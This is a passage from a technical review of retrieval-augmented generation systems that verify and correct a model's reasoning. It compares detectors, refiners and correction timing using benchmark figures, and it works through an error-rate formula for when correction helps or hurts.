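| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Baseless | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Baseless | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
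| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |

The fourth claim depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4. No single block contains all three, so only the check against the full context can show that the claim is supported. Multi-hop conclusions pose the same problem for a verifier that checks each claim against only one cited passage.

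Yu and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged answers that contained an error, and recall, the share of answers with errors that the system flagged. On RAGTruth++, a set of 408 answers with detailed human labels, precision was 84.5% and recall was 71.8%. Without the check against the full context, recall fell to 65.5%. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, precision was 78.1% and recall was 92.0%, and the full-context check did not change the combined score.

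The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.776 on RAGTruth++, 83% higher than the best rival detector's 0.424. But GPT-4o mini, the model inside their system, reached 0.727 when given the context, question and answer in a single prompt. Most of the lead over the other detectors therefore comes from the model, not from the four stages. The stages help much more with marking which words in an answer are unsupported, information a refiner needs to correct the answer. On that task, F1 was 0.404 with the full system and 0.081 with the single prompt.

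The choice of model also affects the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, raised recall on the larger set to 99.2% but lowered precision to 66.3%, so about a third of the flagged answers had no labelled error. With either model, the system can miss changes in certainty, such as when an answer states a source's tentative suggestion as fact. It can also flag sound answers when the passages repeat or contradict one another. Checking one answer with GPT-4o mini cost about one cent.

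These scores depend on human labels, so a detector loses points when it flags a real error that the annotators missed. The original annotators of RAGTruth, a widely used collection of labelled answers, missed many. They marked 86 errors in the 408 answers later used for RAGTruth++, and new annotators raised the total for those answers to 865.

Yu and colleagues revised the labels for the full test set. A language model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed those. In 676 of them, the reviewers found at least one error where the original annotators had marked none. Many of these errors were small. In one source, 95 passengers and five crew fell ill, 100 people in total, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changed the plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". The reviewers spot-checked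 only 70 of the answers where the model's labels matched the original ones, so errors missed by both the model and the original annotators could remain.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The checkers described so far mostly judge the text. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector that instead uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, re-expresses these activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any point. RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches in the answer. It keeps the 1,000 features that best distinguish hallucinated from faithful answers in a labelled training set, then adds up how much each contributes to the risk of hallucination.

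Some features have a recognisable meaning. One in Llama 3.1 8B is active when an answer is about to give an unsupported number or date, such as "at the age of 34" when the context mentions no age. When Xiong and colleagues set this feature to a high value, the model continued "at the age of" with "an unspecified age" instead of inventing an age. This suggests that the feature influences what the model writes and is not merely correlated with errors, though the test covered only a few examples.

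On RAGTruth, RAGLens reached 75.8% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and hallucinated answers) with Llama 2 7B and 83.3% with Llama 2 13B. Prompting the same models to judge the answers gave 67.0% and 73.0%. These models are old and fairly small, and the comparison does not show that RAGLens would beat a strong separate judge.

The detector's performance also depends on its training data. Xiong and colleagues measured how well detectors transfer between datasets using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries. A detector trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, so it would miss many hallucinations in a new setting.

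RAGLens needs a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide. An open model can still check text that a closed model wrote. But features do not carry over between models, so each new checking model needs its own autoencoder and a newly trained detector.

RAGLens can highlight suspicious words, but it does not return the passage that contradicts them. The highlights still seem to help with correction. Two people judged 45 answers by Llama 2 7B and found hallucinations in 71%. This fell to 62% when the model revised its answers with only a warning from RAGLens, and to 56% when it revised them with the suspicious words marked, a difference of three answers between the two methods.

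### How well models find errors in reasoning

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) provide the most detailed test of rationale checking. They gave ten models a question and its source text, asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations, and had people label 2,044 of the steps. A step passes if the source text supports it or if it follows logically from one or more passages in that text. A step that adds information from outside the text fails, even if the information is true.

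The annotators worked in two pairs. Both members of a pair labelled each step independently, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements. Agreement within pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error. Trained people can therefore apply this standard fairly consistently, whereas the four-example pilot showed wide disagreement.

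To find the error types, the researchers had a model describe what was wrong with over 30,000 steps in its own words, grouped similar descriptions by computer, and merged the groups by hand. Four types came from multi-hop questions and four from logic questions in standardised exams:

| Error type | Example from *GRACE* |
|---|---|
| **Multi-hop questions** | |
| Groundedness violation | A film director died in Rome, because the film is Italian and the only embassy mentioned is there |
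| Contradiction | The Russians won the Battle of Borodino, though the text names the French as winners |
| Confusion | Finland uses the term "hogeschool", which the text gives for the Netherlands |
| Evidence neglect | The references do not mention when the Circus Maximus was built, though one gives a period |
| **Logic questions** | |
| Reversed reasoning | A group needs an "inability to unite" to influence legislation, though the text requires unity |
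| Wrong argument reading | Napoleon belonged to the alliance that fought against him |
| Rule violation | Berto goes to Canada, though the text excludes it |
| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics become "every" advance |

Groundedness violations made up 46% of the errors on multi-hop questions. A verifier using the *Reason and Verify* labels can accept errors of this type. In one case, a model had to name the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team was based. The passages did not establish which city that was, so the model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and it answered correctly. The annotators marked the step as unsupported, but a *Reason and Verify* verifier could have labeled it CORRECT-ADDITIONAL.

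Pham and colleagues then asked models to find the bad steps and name the type of error. The scores are F1, here out of 100:

| Model | Finding unsupported steps | Naming the error type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on *GRACE* | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |

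Even the best model made many mistakes, and most models were much worse at naming an error than at noticing one. This matters for Factual Evidence because the refiner relies on the verifier's explanation. The small untrained models did poorly at both noticing and naming errors, although training on labelled steps closed much of the gap for Qwen3-8B.

Listing error types in the prompt helped even when the score counted only whether a step was supported. Without the list, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. This supports using detailed labels like those in Factual Evidence, even if the system acts only on the verdict. Checking one step at a time had no consistent benefit, as it lowered Gemma's score by about ten points and raised Qwen's by one.

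The test set makes checking look harder than it usually is, because the researchers chose reasoning on which three language models had disagreed when judging a much larger collection. Qwen3.5-27B was one of those models, so the selection favoured cases that were likely to be difficult for it. People found 44% of steps unsupported on one multi-hop set and 49% on the other, but these rates apply to disputed cases, not to ordinary output.

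Among the chains of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a test of final answers can miss many faulty rationales. The exact share would probably differ on ordinary output. Some of these errors did no lasting harm. In one logic question, the model first accepted an accusation of fraud, then corrected itself after noticing that the seller had not known about the defect. In the airport example, the model's memory happened to be right.

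A checker can also supply a training signal. Pham and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the reward it receives. They rewarded one version for good answers in the right format, and the other for the same things plus the share of its steps that a small checker, trained on *GRACE*, accepted.

| Model and reward | Answer score (F1), multi-hop questions | Supported steps (%) |
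|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.7B, answers only | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B, answers and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B, before training | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| 4B, answers only | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| 4B, answers and steps | 55.2 | 78.7 |
| 8B, before training | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| 8B, answers only | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| 8B, answers and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only answers made the smallest and largest models better at answering but slightly worse at supporting their steps. Adding the checker's reward improved both scores at every size, though the gain in supported steps was large only for the smallest model. The percentages in the last column come from Qwen3.5-27B, which also helped label the checker's training data, so part of the gain may reflect steps that suit this judge's standards. A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave the same pattern for the smallest and largest models,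 but another Gemma model had also helped label that data.

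## Correcting the rationale and answering from it

In Factual Evidence, the refiner's prompt contains the question, the retrieved passages, the whole rationale, and the verifier's labels and written reasons. The model uses the reasons to rewrite the statements that failed and returns a complete rationale. If the verifier rejects nothing, the system can skip this step.

### What a repair does to a statement

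In the eflornithine example, the verifier gave the label INCORRECT-ILLOGICAL to the inference from finasteride that eflornithine may reduce hair growth. The refiner kept the fact about finasteride and replaced the inference with a remark that the text does not support it.

This repair removed a claim and added no knowledge. The final answer cites three other statements and does not use the repaired one. It states that eflornithine "affects the rate of hair growth" by inhibiting cell division, but does not explicitly state that hair grows more slowly. The rejected conclusion was true, since doctors prescribe eflornithine cream to slow the growth of facial hair. The repair made the rationale more faithful to the context but lost a correct and useful point that the model had reached by bad reasoning.

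A refiner can do more when the passages contain the right information. For example, it can correct the Tarvexin limit from 40 mg to 20 mg.

### When correction lowers the error rate

A refiner can also make a correct statement wrong if the verifier rejected it by mistake. Whether correction helps overall depends on how many statements were wrong to begin with.

Let e be the share of statements that are wrong. The verifier detects a share s of these, and the refiner repairs a share r of the ones detected. The errors that remain are therefore e(1 − sr). The other statements, a share 1 − e, are correct, but the verifier wrongly flags a share f of them, and the refiner damages a share d of those. This adds (1 − e)fd new errors, so the error rate after correction is

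e′ = e(1 − sr) + (1 − e)fd

Suppose that s = 0.8, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and d = 0.2. These values are illustrative, as Muneeswaran and colleagues did not measure them for Factual Evidence. For 1,000 statements, they give:

| Number of statements | Draft with 20% wrong | Draft with 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before correction | 200 | 20 |
| Detected and repaired | 112 | 11.2 |
| Still wrong | 88 | 8.8 |
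| Correct, but flagged and damaged | 16 | 19.6 |
| Wrong after correction | 104 | 28.4 |

The same verifier and refiner cut the weaker draft's error rate from 20% to 10.4% but raise the stronger draft's from 2% to 2.8%. Repairs equal damage when the draft's error rate is e = fd/(sr + fd), or about 3.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate would lower this break-even point to about 1.8%, while detecting every error would lower it only to 2.8%. For a draft that is already good, avoiding false alarms therefore matters more than catching the last few errors.

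*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any step that revises a model's output. It combines detection and repair into one correction rate (sr in the formula above), and false alarms and damage into one corruption rate (fd). If 75% of outputs start out right, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate for the step to help. If 95% start out right, it must be more than 19 times the corruption rate.

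Reitich applied this to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Only 9 answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 fixed at most 9 and must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

The rates also depend on the setting. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, before it answered. This corrected 32 wrong answers and made 114 correct ones wrong. When he swapped the models' roles, the worked solutions corrected 263 answers and made 10 wrong. A correction rate measured with one model or on one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another.

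### Correcting everything, or only what fails the check

In *RAC*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested an earlier form of correction that works on finished answers. Their system, Retrieval Augmented Correction, splits an answer into single facts, compares them with documents from one search, then rewrites facts and revises the answer to match. One version tries to correct every fact, which amounts to setting both s and f to 1 in the formula. Another first labels each fact true, false or not mentioned, and corrects only the false ones.

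The researchers asked models to write short biographies and measured the share of facts that agreed with Wikipedia. In these tests, each model checked and corrected its own text:

| Correct facts (%) | No correction | Correct every fact | Correct only facts labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no retrieval before writing | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain RAG | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |
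| Llama 3 8B, no retrieval before writing | 51.1 | 76.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain RAG | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no retrieval before writing | 49.8 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B, plain RAG | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

About half the facts in the drafts written without retrieval were wrong, and correcting every fact helped greatly. Checking the facts first and correcting only those flagged removed most of that benefit, presumably because these small models missed many of their own errors. In drafts written with plain RAG, about nine facts in ten were already right. Correcting every fact then lowered Llama 2's score by almost nine points, while checking first avoided the loss but gained only half a point. Mistral did not show the same drop, so how accurate a draft must be before correcting every fact stops helping differs between models.

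The gains in the rows without retrieval are large partly because the model was first given the documents during correction. Plain RAG without correction still scored higher than any of the corrected drafts in those rows.

The RAC system keeps facts that the documents do not mention, because dropping them gave worse results in early tests. It would therefore keep the advice to take Tarvexin with food. This suits a system designed for accuracy, but a context-faithful answer would have to omit the advice.

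False alarms also explain much of the damage when models review their own answers to science questions. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, reports that self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was not a mistake. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where the models had more correct answers to lose. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect and notes that it matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

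Access to the source can sharply reduce the damage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested a model that corrected its own speech transcripts with and without the original audio. Without the audio, the model introduced errors into between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free transcripts in three collections, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it did so in between 1.0% and 2.6%. Some of these percentages are based on few error-free transcripts, and the model also fixed slightly fewer errors with the audio because it made fewer changes overall. Still, the result supports giving the refiner the passages as well as the verifier's feedback, as Factual Evidence does.

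### Finding errors and fixing them

The formula treats detecting and repairing errors as separate abilities, and researchers have tried to find out which one limits models. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) told models where the mistake was in a chain of reasoning and had them redo the reasoning from that point. This fixed more answers than it spoiled and helped considerably more than restarting from a random step. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle.

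*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) complicates that conclusion. Researchers told five models whether each of their multiple-choice answers was right, without revealing the correct option. All five scored higher than when they reviewed their answers unaided, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Some of that gain may require no reasoning. Each question had four options, so a model that rejected its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors on average. The share of errors that models fixed varied, and the researchers found no general ability to correct known errors.

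*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured error detection and error correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model detected 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Detection therefore does not reliably predict correction. The researchers suggest that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. If so, self-correction would become less worthwhile as the writer improves, because the writer would make fewer errors and the refiner could repair a smaller share of them.

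Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears in the prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives an example in which a model states in its own reply that 1 + 1 is 3 and ends its turn without correcting it. When the same error appears in a user's message, the model points it out and gives the right answer. Factual Evidence places the finished rationale in a new prompt, and its verifier refers to the writer as "the student". This may help the model criticise the rationale as if someone else had written it, although Muneeswaran and colleagues did not test this.

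In most of this research, models correct mathematics or exam answers without a source text. A refiner that has the right passage has an easier task, because it can often copy the correct fact. But it still depends on the verifier's explanation, and even the best model that Pham and colleagues tested often misidentified the type of error. Repeating the process without new information is unlikely to solve this. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, rounds of revision after the first, up to five in total, brought almost no further benefit.

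### Correcting the reasoning as the model writes it

Factual Evidence checks the rationale only after all of it has been written. This does little harm when each statement describes a separate passage. In a multi-hop chain, however, a wrong name in the first step can misdirect every later step, and correcting the name afterwards does not redo those steps.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, therefore correct the reasoning one paragraph at a time:

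1. A reasoning model writes a paragraph from memory.
2. A second model lists the factual claims in that paragraph that bear on the question. It does not see earlier paragraphs, since they might distract it.
3. The system searches for the original question and for each claim, taking three documents per search.
4. The second model compares the paragraph with these documents and changes as few words as possible. If the facts are right or the documents are irrelevant, it should leave the paragraph alone.
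5. The reasoning model continues from the corrected paragraph. The system repeats the cycle up to ten times.

One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The reasoning model, working from memory, identified the director as Jim Abrahams and gave his birth date. Plain RAG found the right director, Melanie Mayron, but no passage with her date of birth, so it answered "Unknown".

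The researchers also tried correcting the chain after the model had finished it. The corrector replaced Abrahams with Mayron, but the system had searched for Abrahams's birth date and had no document with Mayron's. The final answer, 1965, was wrong. When the system corrected the first paragraph immediately, the model went on to write about Mayron. It gave the wrong birth date, July 21, 1968, but the system could then search for that claim, and the corrector changed the date to October 20, 1952.

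In this case, the corrector removed the wrong name the model had suggested and supplied the director's name, which made the next search possible. Factual Evidence has no comparable way to fill a gap, because its refiner works with the passages from the original search.

With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, CheckRLM averaged 45.4 over five question sets, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1 and 31.6 for plain RAG. Search-o1 lets the model search while it reasons and adds condensed results to the reasoning chain. The averages combine exact match and F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference.

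The timing of the correction made a large difference on most sets. The table shows F1 scores with QwQ-32B and two correctors, with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first three sets contain multi-hop questions. The questions in IIRC need information from linked Wikipedia articles, and those in SimpleQA are about single facts.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC | SimpleQA |
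|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 52.7 | 46.4 | 19.3 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Correction at the end, 14B | 46.7 | 47.6 | 24.3 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Correction during reasoning, 14B | 61.6 | 65.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Correction at the end, 70B | 58.8 | 60.2 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Correction during reasoning, 70B | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.6 | 33.1 | 40.0 |

With the smaller corrector, correcting the rationale only at the end was worse than plain RAG on HotpotQA and SimpleQA. Correcting during the reasoning was better in every comparison, but this version also searches again after each paragraph, with queries that reflect earlier corrections. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of early correction from that of better searches.

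CheckRLM's lead also depends partly on the choice of corrector. It averaged 45.4 with Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the reasoning model it corrects. With three smaller correctors, the average was between 37.8 and 40.5, well above plain RAG but below Search-o1. Training the 14-billion-parameter corrector for the task raised its average from 40.5 to about 42.6, slightly above Search-o1.

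Xu and colleagues found that changing a few words worked better than adding explanations. When the corrector also inserted a summary of the documents, F1 fell from 73.4 to 71.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 40.0 to 38.5 on SimpleQA, and barely changed on the other three datasets. If the search had found nothing relevant, the corrector tended to write that in the summary, and the reasoning model sometimes then treated the question as unanswerable and stopped.

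The repaired eflornithine statement contains a similar remark. Such a remark could make Factual Evidence's answerer too cautious, although the answerer ignored it in that example. Stopping may be the right response for a user who wants answers only from the documents, but it counts as a failure when scores are based on reference answers.

*Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoV-RAG (chain-of-verification RAG), an earlier system that also used checking to improve the search. Its verification module scores and judges the results, and can rewrite the query to retrieve new text.

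### What the answerer sees

In Factual Evidence, the last prompt contains only the question and the corrected rationale R′:

A = G(q, R′)

Muneeswaran and colleagues leave out the passages because they consider the rationale sufficient support. The model cites the rationale's passage identifiers in its answer. When they removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the verifier and refiner together added about three points of accuracy.

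Withholding the passages keeps unchecked text out of the final prompt, so the answerer cannot misread a long table or take a dose from an irrelevant paragraph. In the Tarvexin example, it receives the corrected limit of 20 mg without the general limit of 40 mg, unless the rationale mentions both.

This protection is incomplete because the answerer can still use what it learned in training. It can add that patients should take the drug with food even after the refiner has removed that advice, and no later step corrects the answer. Muneeswaran and colleagues suggest monitoring a live system with a score for whether the context supports the answer's claims, but this would only detect unsupported claims.

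The answerer also cannot recover a detail that the rationale omitted. Suppose the leaflet sets a limit of 20 mg in severe kidney disease and 10 mg on days when the patient has dialysis. If the rationale includes only the 20 mg limit, the verifier will accept the rationale because it checks only the statements that are present, and the answerer will not receive the dialysis limit. A model using plain RAG might also miss that limit, but it would have the sentence in its prompt.

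An answerer could receive both the corrected rationale and the passages. This would restore details the rationale omitted, but also bring back the text that the checks were meant to filter. The ablation does not include this version, so it is unclear whether filtering out that text is worth losing the details.

### Checking that the answer follows from the reasoning

Even when the rationale is correct, the model can still contradict it in the final answer. *CogRAG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this on multiple-choice questions from a qualifying exam for dietitians. The model first fills in a short structured proof. For factual questions, the proof gives a key fact, the evidence, and reasons to reject the other options. For harder questions, it lists the known conditions and relevant rules, applies the rules, and compares the options.

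A verifier then checks whether the chosen option follows from the proof. If the model has chosen option B but the proof rules it out, the model must choose again using the same proof. It may not write new reasoning, so it cannot invent a justification for the first choice.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B, keeping the retrieved evidence the same for each method:

| Method | No valid answer (%) | Answers consistent with the reasoning (%) | Accuracy (%) |
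|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.0 | – | 79.5 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 7.6 | 97.4 | 80.1 |
| Structured proof and consistency check | 1.4 | 100.0 | 83.7 |

The perfect consistency score is expected, because the system re-selects any answer that fails the check. Consistency accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. With ordinary chain of thought, 2.6% of valid answers contradicted the reasoning, while 7.6% of outputs gave no valid answer. The structured format sharply reduced the number of outputs without a valid answer, which probably improved accuracy more than resolving contradictions did.

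Making an answer consistent with its rationale can make the answer wrong if the rationale is wrong. In the InstructRAG example about Catherine Tishem's birthplace, CogRAG's check would flag the mismatch between rationale and answer, and choosing again from the same rationale would replace the correct "Norwich" with "Antwerp". A consistency check therefore needs a sound rationale, but Wang and colleagues' verifier does not separately test each statement in the proof against its source.

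### Keeping the evidence and discarding the reasoning

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (EIR; Diehl and Lim, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Factual Evidence. It uses the model's reasoning to decide what to read but withholds that reasoning from the final call. During the search, the model lists the information it still needs and, separately, the conclusions it has drawn. The system also stores an exact copy of every sentence the model reads, apart from these lists. When the search ends, a new call to the same model receives only the question and the stored sentences.

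In their example, the question is who was the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The passages identify his mother as Eleanor de Bohun and her sister as Mary de Bohun. The model reached a wrong provisional answer during the search, but in the final call it worked out the correct one, "Mary de Bohun", from the passages. If the system had carried the wrong answer forward, it would have needed a verifier to detect the mistake.

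Diehl and Lim tested EIR on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. They compared it with two methods that try to correct the process, Agentic SSR and Reflexion. Agentic SSR checks each planned action and can revise it. Reflexion could make up to five attempts in this test and stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference, a stopping rule that would not be available in real use.

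| Method | Average answer F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| EIR | 66.9 | 4.85 |
| Reflexion, up to five attempts | 58.6 | 12.41 |
| Agentic SSR | 47.5 | 35.29 |

EIR scored higher with far fewer calls, even though Reflexion had help from the reference answers. Reflexion did produce more exact matches in one of the six combinations of model and question set, MuSiQue with Haiku 4.5.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the final call more directly. The model searched 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs for evidence, and the researchers compared the answer it submitted at the end of the search with the answer from the final call. The final call raised F1 by 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and by 6.9 for Haiku 4.5. Some of this gain may come from the separate prompt producing more concise answers, which F1 rewards, rather than from discarding bad reasoning.

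Diehl and Lim also tried repairing the conclusions during the search. When one conclusion changed, they used extra calls to revise the others that depended on it. They compared applying these repairs with making the same calls and ignoring the results. Applying the repairs significantly improved F1 in only one of six comparisons. This is weaker evidence about a refiner like Factual Evidence's, because EIR's final call does not include the conclusions, so the repairs could affect the answer only by changing what the model read next.

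EIR's last step closely resembles plain RAG, because the model answers from the collected source text and no verifier checks the answer. A simpler method that put every supplied paragraph in one prompt did about as well in three of the six comparisons. It scored 3.1 points higher than EIR on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, and about 6 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA with both models. Each prompt held only ten or twenty paragraphs, and this method would not work for a large collection.

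EIR can restore a detail that the model overlooked in its notes, such as the lower dose on dialysis days, but only if the model has read the paragraph that contains it. For 45% of the 2,758 EIR answers that did not exactly match the reference, the model had missed at least one necessary paragraph. When the researchers supplied the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 27% of those answers became exact matches, compared with about 1% when they repeated it with the original evidence. For the other 55%, the model had read every necessary paragraph, although some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently from the reference.

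## How the pipeline compares with plain retrieval, and what it costs

Muneeswaran and colleagues tested their full sequence against plain RAG in 2023. The experiment still matters because much of the later research covers only one or two of the steps, although newer models have long replaced the ones it used. The reported gains are large and come mostly from writing the rationale, but checking and correcting it account for most of the extra text the model has to read.

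### The 2023 experiment

The two test sets were PubMedQA, which has 1,000 questions annotated by experts, and Adverse Effect QA (AEQA), a private set of 200 difficult questions covering 40 drugs. Specialists chose the AEQA questions and their answers from a collection of 19,432 documents about drugs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B answered the questions without retrieval, with plain RAG and with Factual Evidence. Whenever retrieval was used, the same retriever fetched five chunks of text per question. For the accuracy score, GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and judged it correct or incorrect. The faithfulness score measures whether the context supports the claims in the answer.

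| Model and method | PubMedQA, faithfulness (%) | PubMedQA, accuracy (%) | AEQA, faithfulness (%) | AEQA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no retrieval | 56.7 | 55.9 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5, plain RAG | 72.4 | 72.7 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3.5, Factual Evidence | 86.5 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 96.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, no retrieval | 8.8 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain RAG | 7.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
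| Llama-2-7B, Factual Evidence | 27.2 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, no retrieval | 15.0 | 21.1 | 24.2 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Factual Evidence | 70.8 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 68.2 |

With GPT-3.5, Factual Evidence raised accuracy over plain RAG by 15.8 percentage points on PubMedQA and 21.7 percentage points on AEQA. Muneeswaran and colleagues call these improvements "relative", but the relative increases were 22% and 29%. The share of wrong answers fell from 27% to 12% on PubMedQA and from 25% to 3% on AEQA.

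The faithfulness score measures whether an answer agrees with the context, even if the model never saw that context. In the first row, GPT-3.5 answered from memory without any context and still scored 56.7% on PubMedQA. Some of the agreement in the other rows may also come from memory.

Llama-2-7B's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy with plain RAG was below 10% on both sets, and on PubMedQA it did slightly worse with retrieval than without. Scores this low suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

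The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 32,000 examples that follow the pipeline's prompts. With Factual Evidence, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2% on PubMedQA, against 72.7% for GPT-3.5 with plain RAG, and was seven points behind GPT-3.5 with plain RAG on AEQA. They did not test the fine-tuned model with plain RAG, so the pipeline's own contribution is unknown. The training may have made the model better at reading passages, which would have helped plain RAG too.

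### Most of the gain comes before any checking

Muneeswaran and colleagues then tested reduced versions of the system. The full system's scores match those of GPT-3.5 on AEQA, so this ablation evidently used the drug questions.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, according to the ablation | 65.21 | 75.11 |
| Plain RAG, according to the main results | 75.19 | 58.20 |
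| Rationale and answer written in one call | 88.43 | 72.73 |
| Rationale and answer in separate calls, no verifier or refiner | 93.78 | 80.26 |
| Full system, with short facts instead of paragraphs | 91.27 | 76.96 |
| Full system | 96.85 | 83.24 |

Plain RAG's scores should be the same in the main results and the ablation, but they differ by 10 points in accuracy and 17 in faithfulness. The most likely explanation is a copying error. In the ablation, plain RAG's accuracy is 65.21, the same as GPT-3.5's accuracy without retrieval, and its faithfulness is 75.11, close to plain RAG's accuracy of 75.19 in the main results.

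The error affects one of the paper's conclusions. The researchers write that every version of Factual Evidence beat plain RAG on both measures, but in their ablation, the version that wrote the rationale and answer in one call was less faithful than plain RAG (72.73% against 75.11%). The claim is true only with the figure from the main results, which is probably the right one.

With the main results as the baseline, accuracy rose by 21.7 points in total. Writing a rationale and answer in one call added 13.2 points, moving the answer to a separate call added 5.4, and the verifier and refiner added 3.1. The same changes added 14.5, 7.5 and 3.0 points to faithfulness. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement on either measure therefore came from the first two changes, before any checking.

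Muneeswaran and colleagues credit working step by step with gains of 8.4 points in accuracy and 10.5 in faithfulness. These figures compare the one-call version with the full system, which separates the calls and also adds a verifier and a refiner. Separating the calls accounts for only 5.4 and 7.5 of those points. In a single call, the passages are still in the prompt when the model writes its answer, whereas the separate answering call contains only the rationale. The smaller gains could therefore come from hiding the passages or simply from using a prompt devoted to answering.

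The version with short facts converted the paragraphs into subject–relation–object triples, which cut the average context from 1,846 to 285 tokens. Losing detail from the source text lowered accuracy on these questions by 5.6 points and faithfulness by 6.3, about twice as much as removing the verifier and refiner did.

### What 200 questions can show

For a share p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

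1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

On the 200 AEQA questions, the pipeline scores 93.8% ± 3.3 points without the verifier and refiner and 96.9% ± 2.4 points with them. If the two samples were independent, the difference would be 3.1 ± 4.1 points, a range that includes zero. The full pipeline's advantage over plain RAG is much more certain, at 21.7 ± 6.5 points on AEQA and, if all 1,000 questions were used, 15.8 ± 3.4 points on PubMedQA.

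Both versions answered the same questions, so the samples are not really independent. Comparing the results question by question could be more precise, but the published totals don't allow it. The difference of 3.1 points amounts to about six questions. If checking fixed six wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it fixed eight and spoiled two, the figure would be about 11%. The second case is quite possible, because false alarms can turn correct statements into wrong ones.

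The real uncertainty is probably larger because the 200 questions cover only 40 drugs, an average of five questions per drug. Answers about the same drug draw on the same documents, so they may be right or wrong together.

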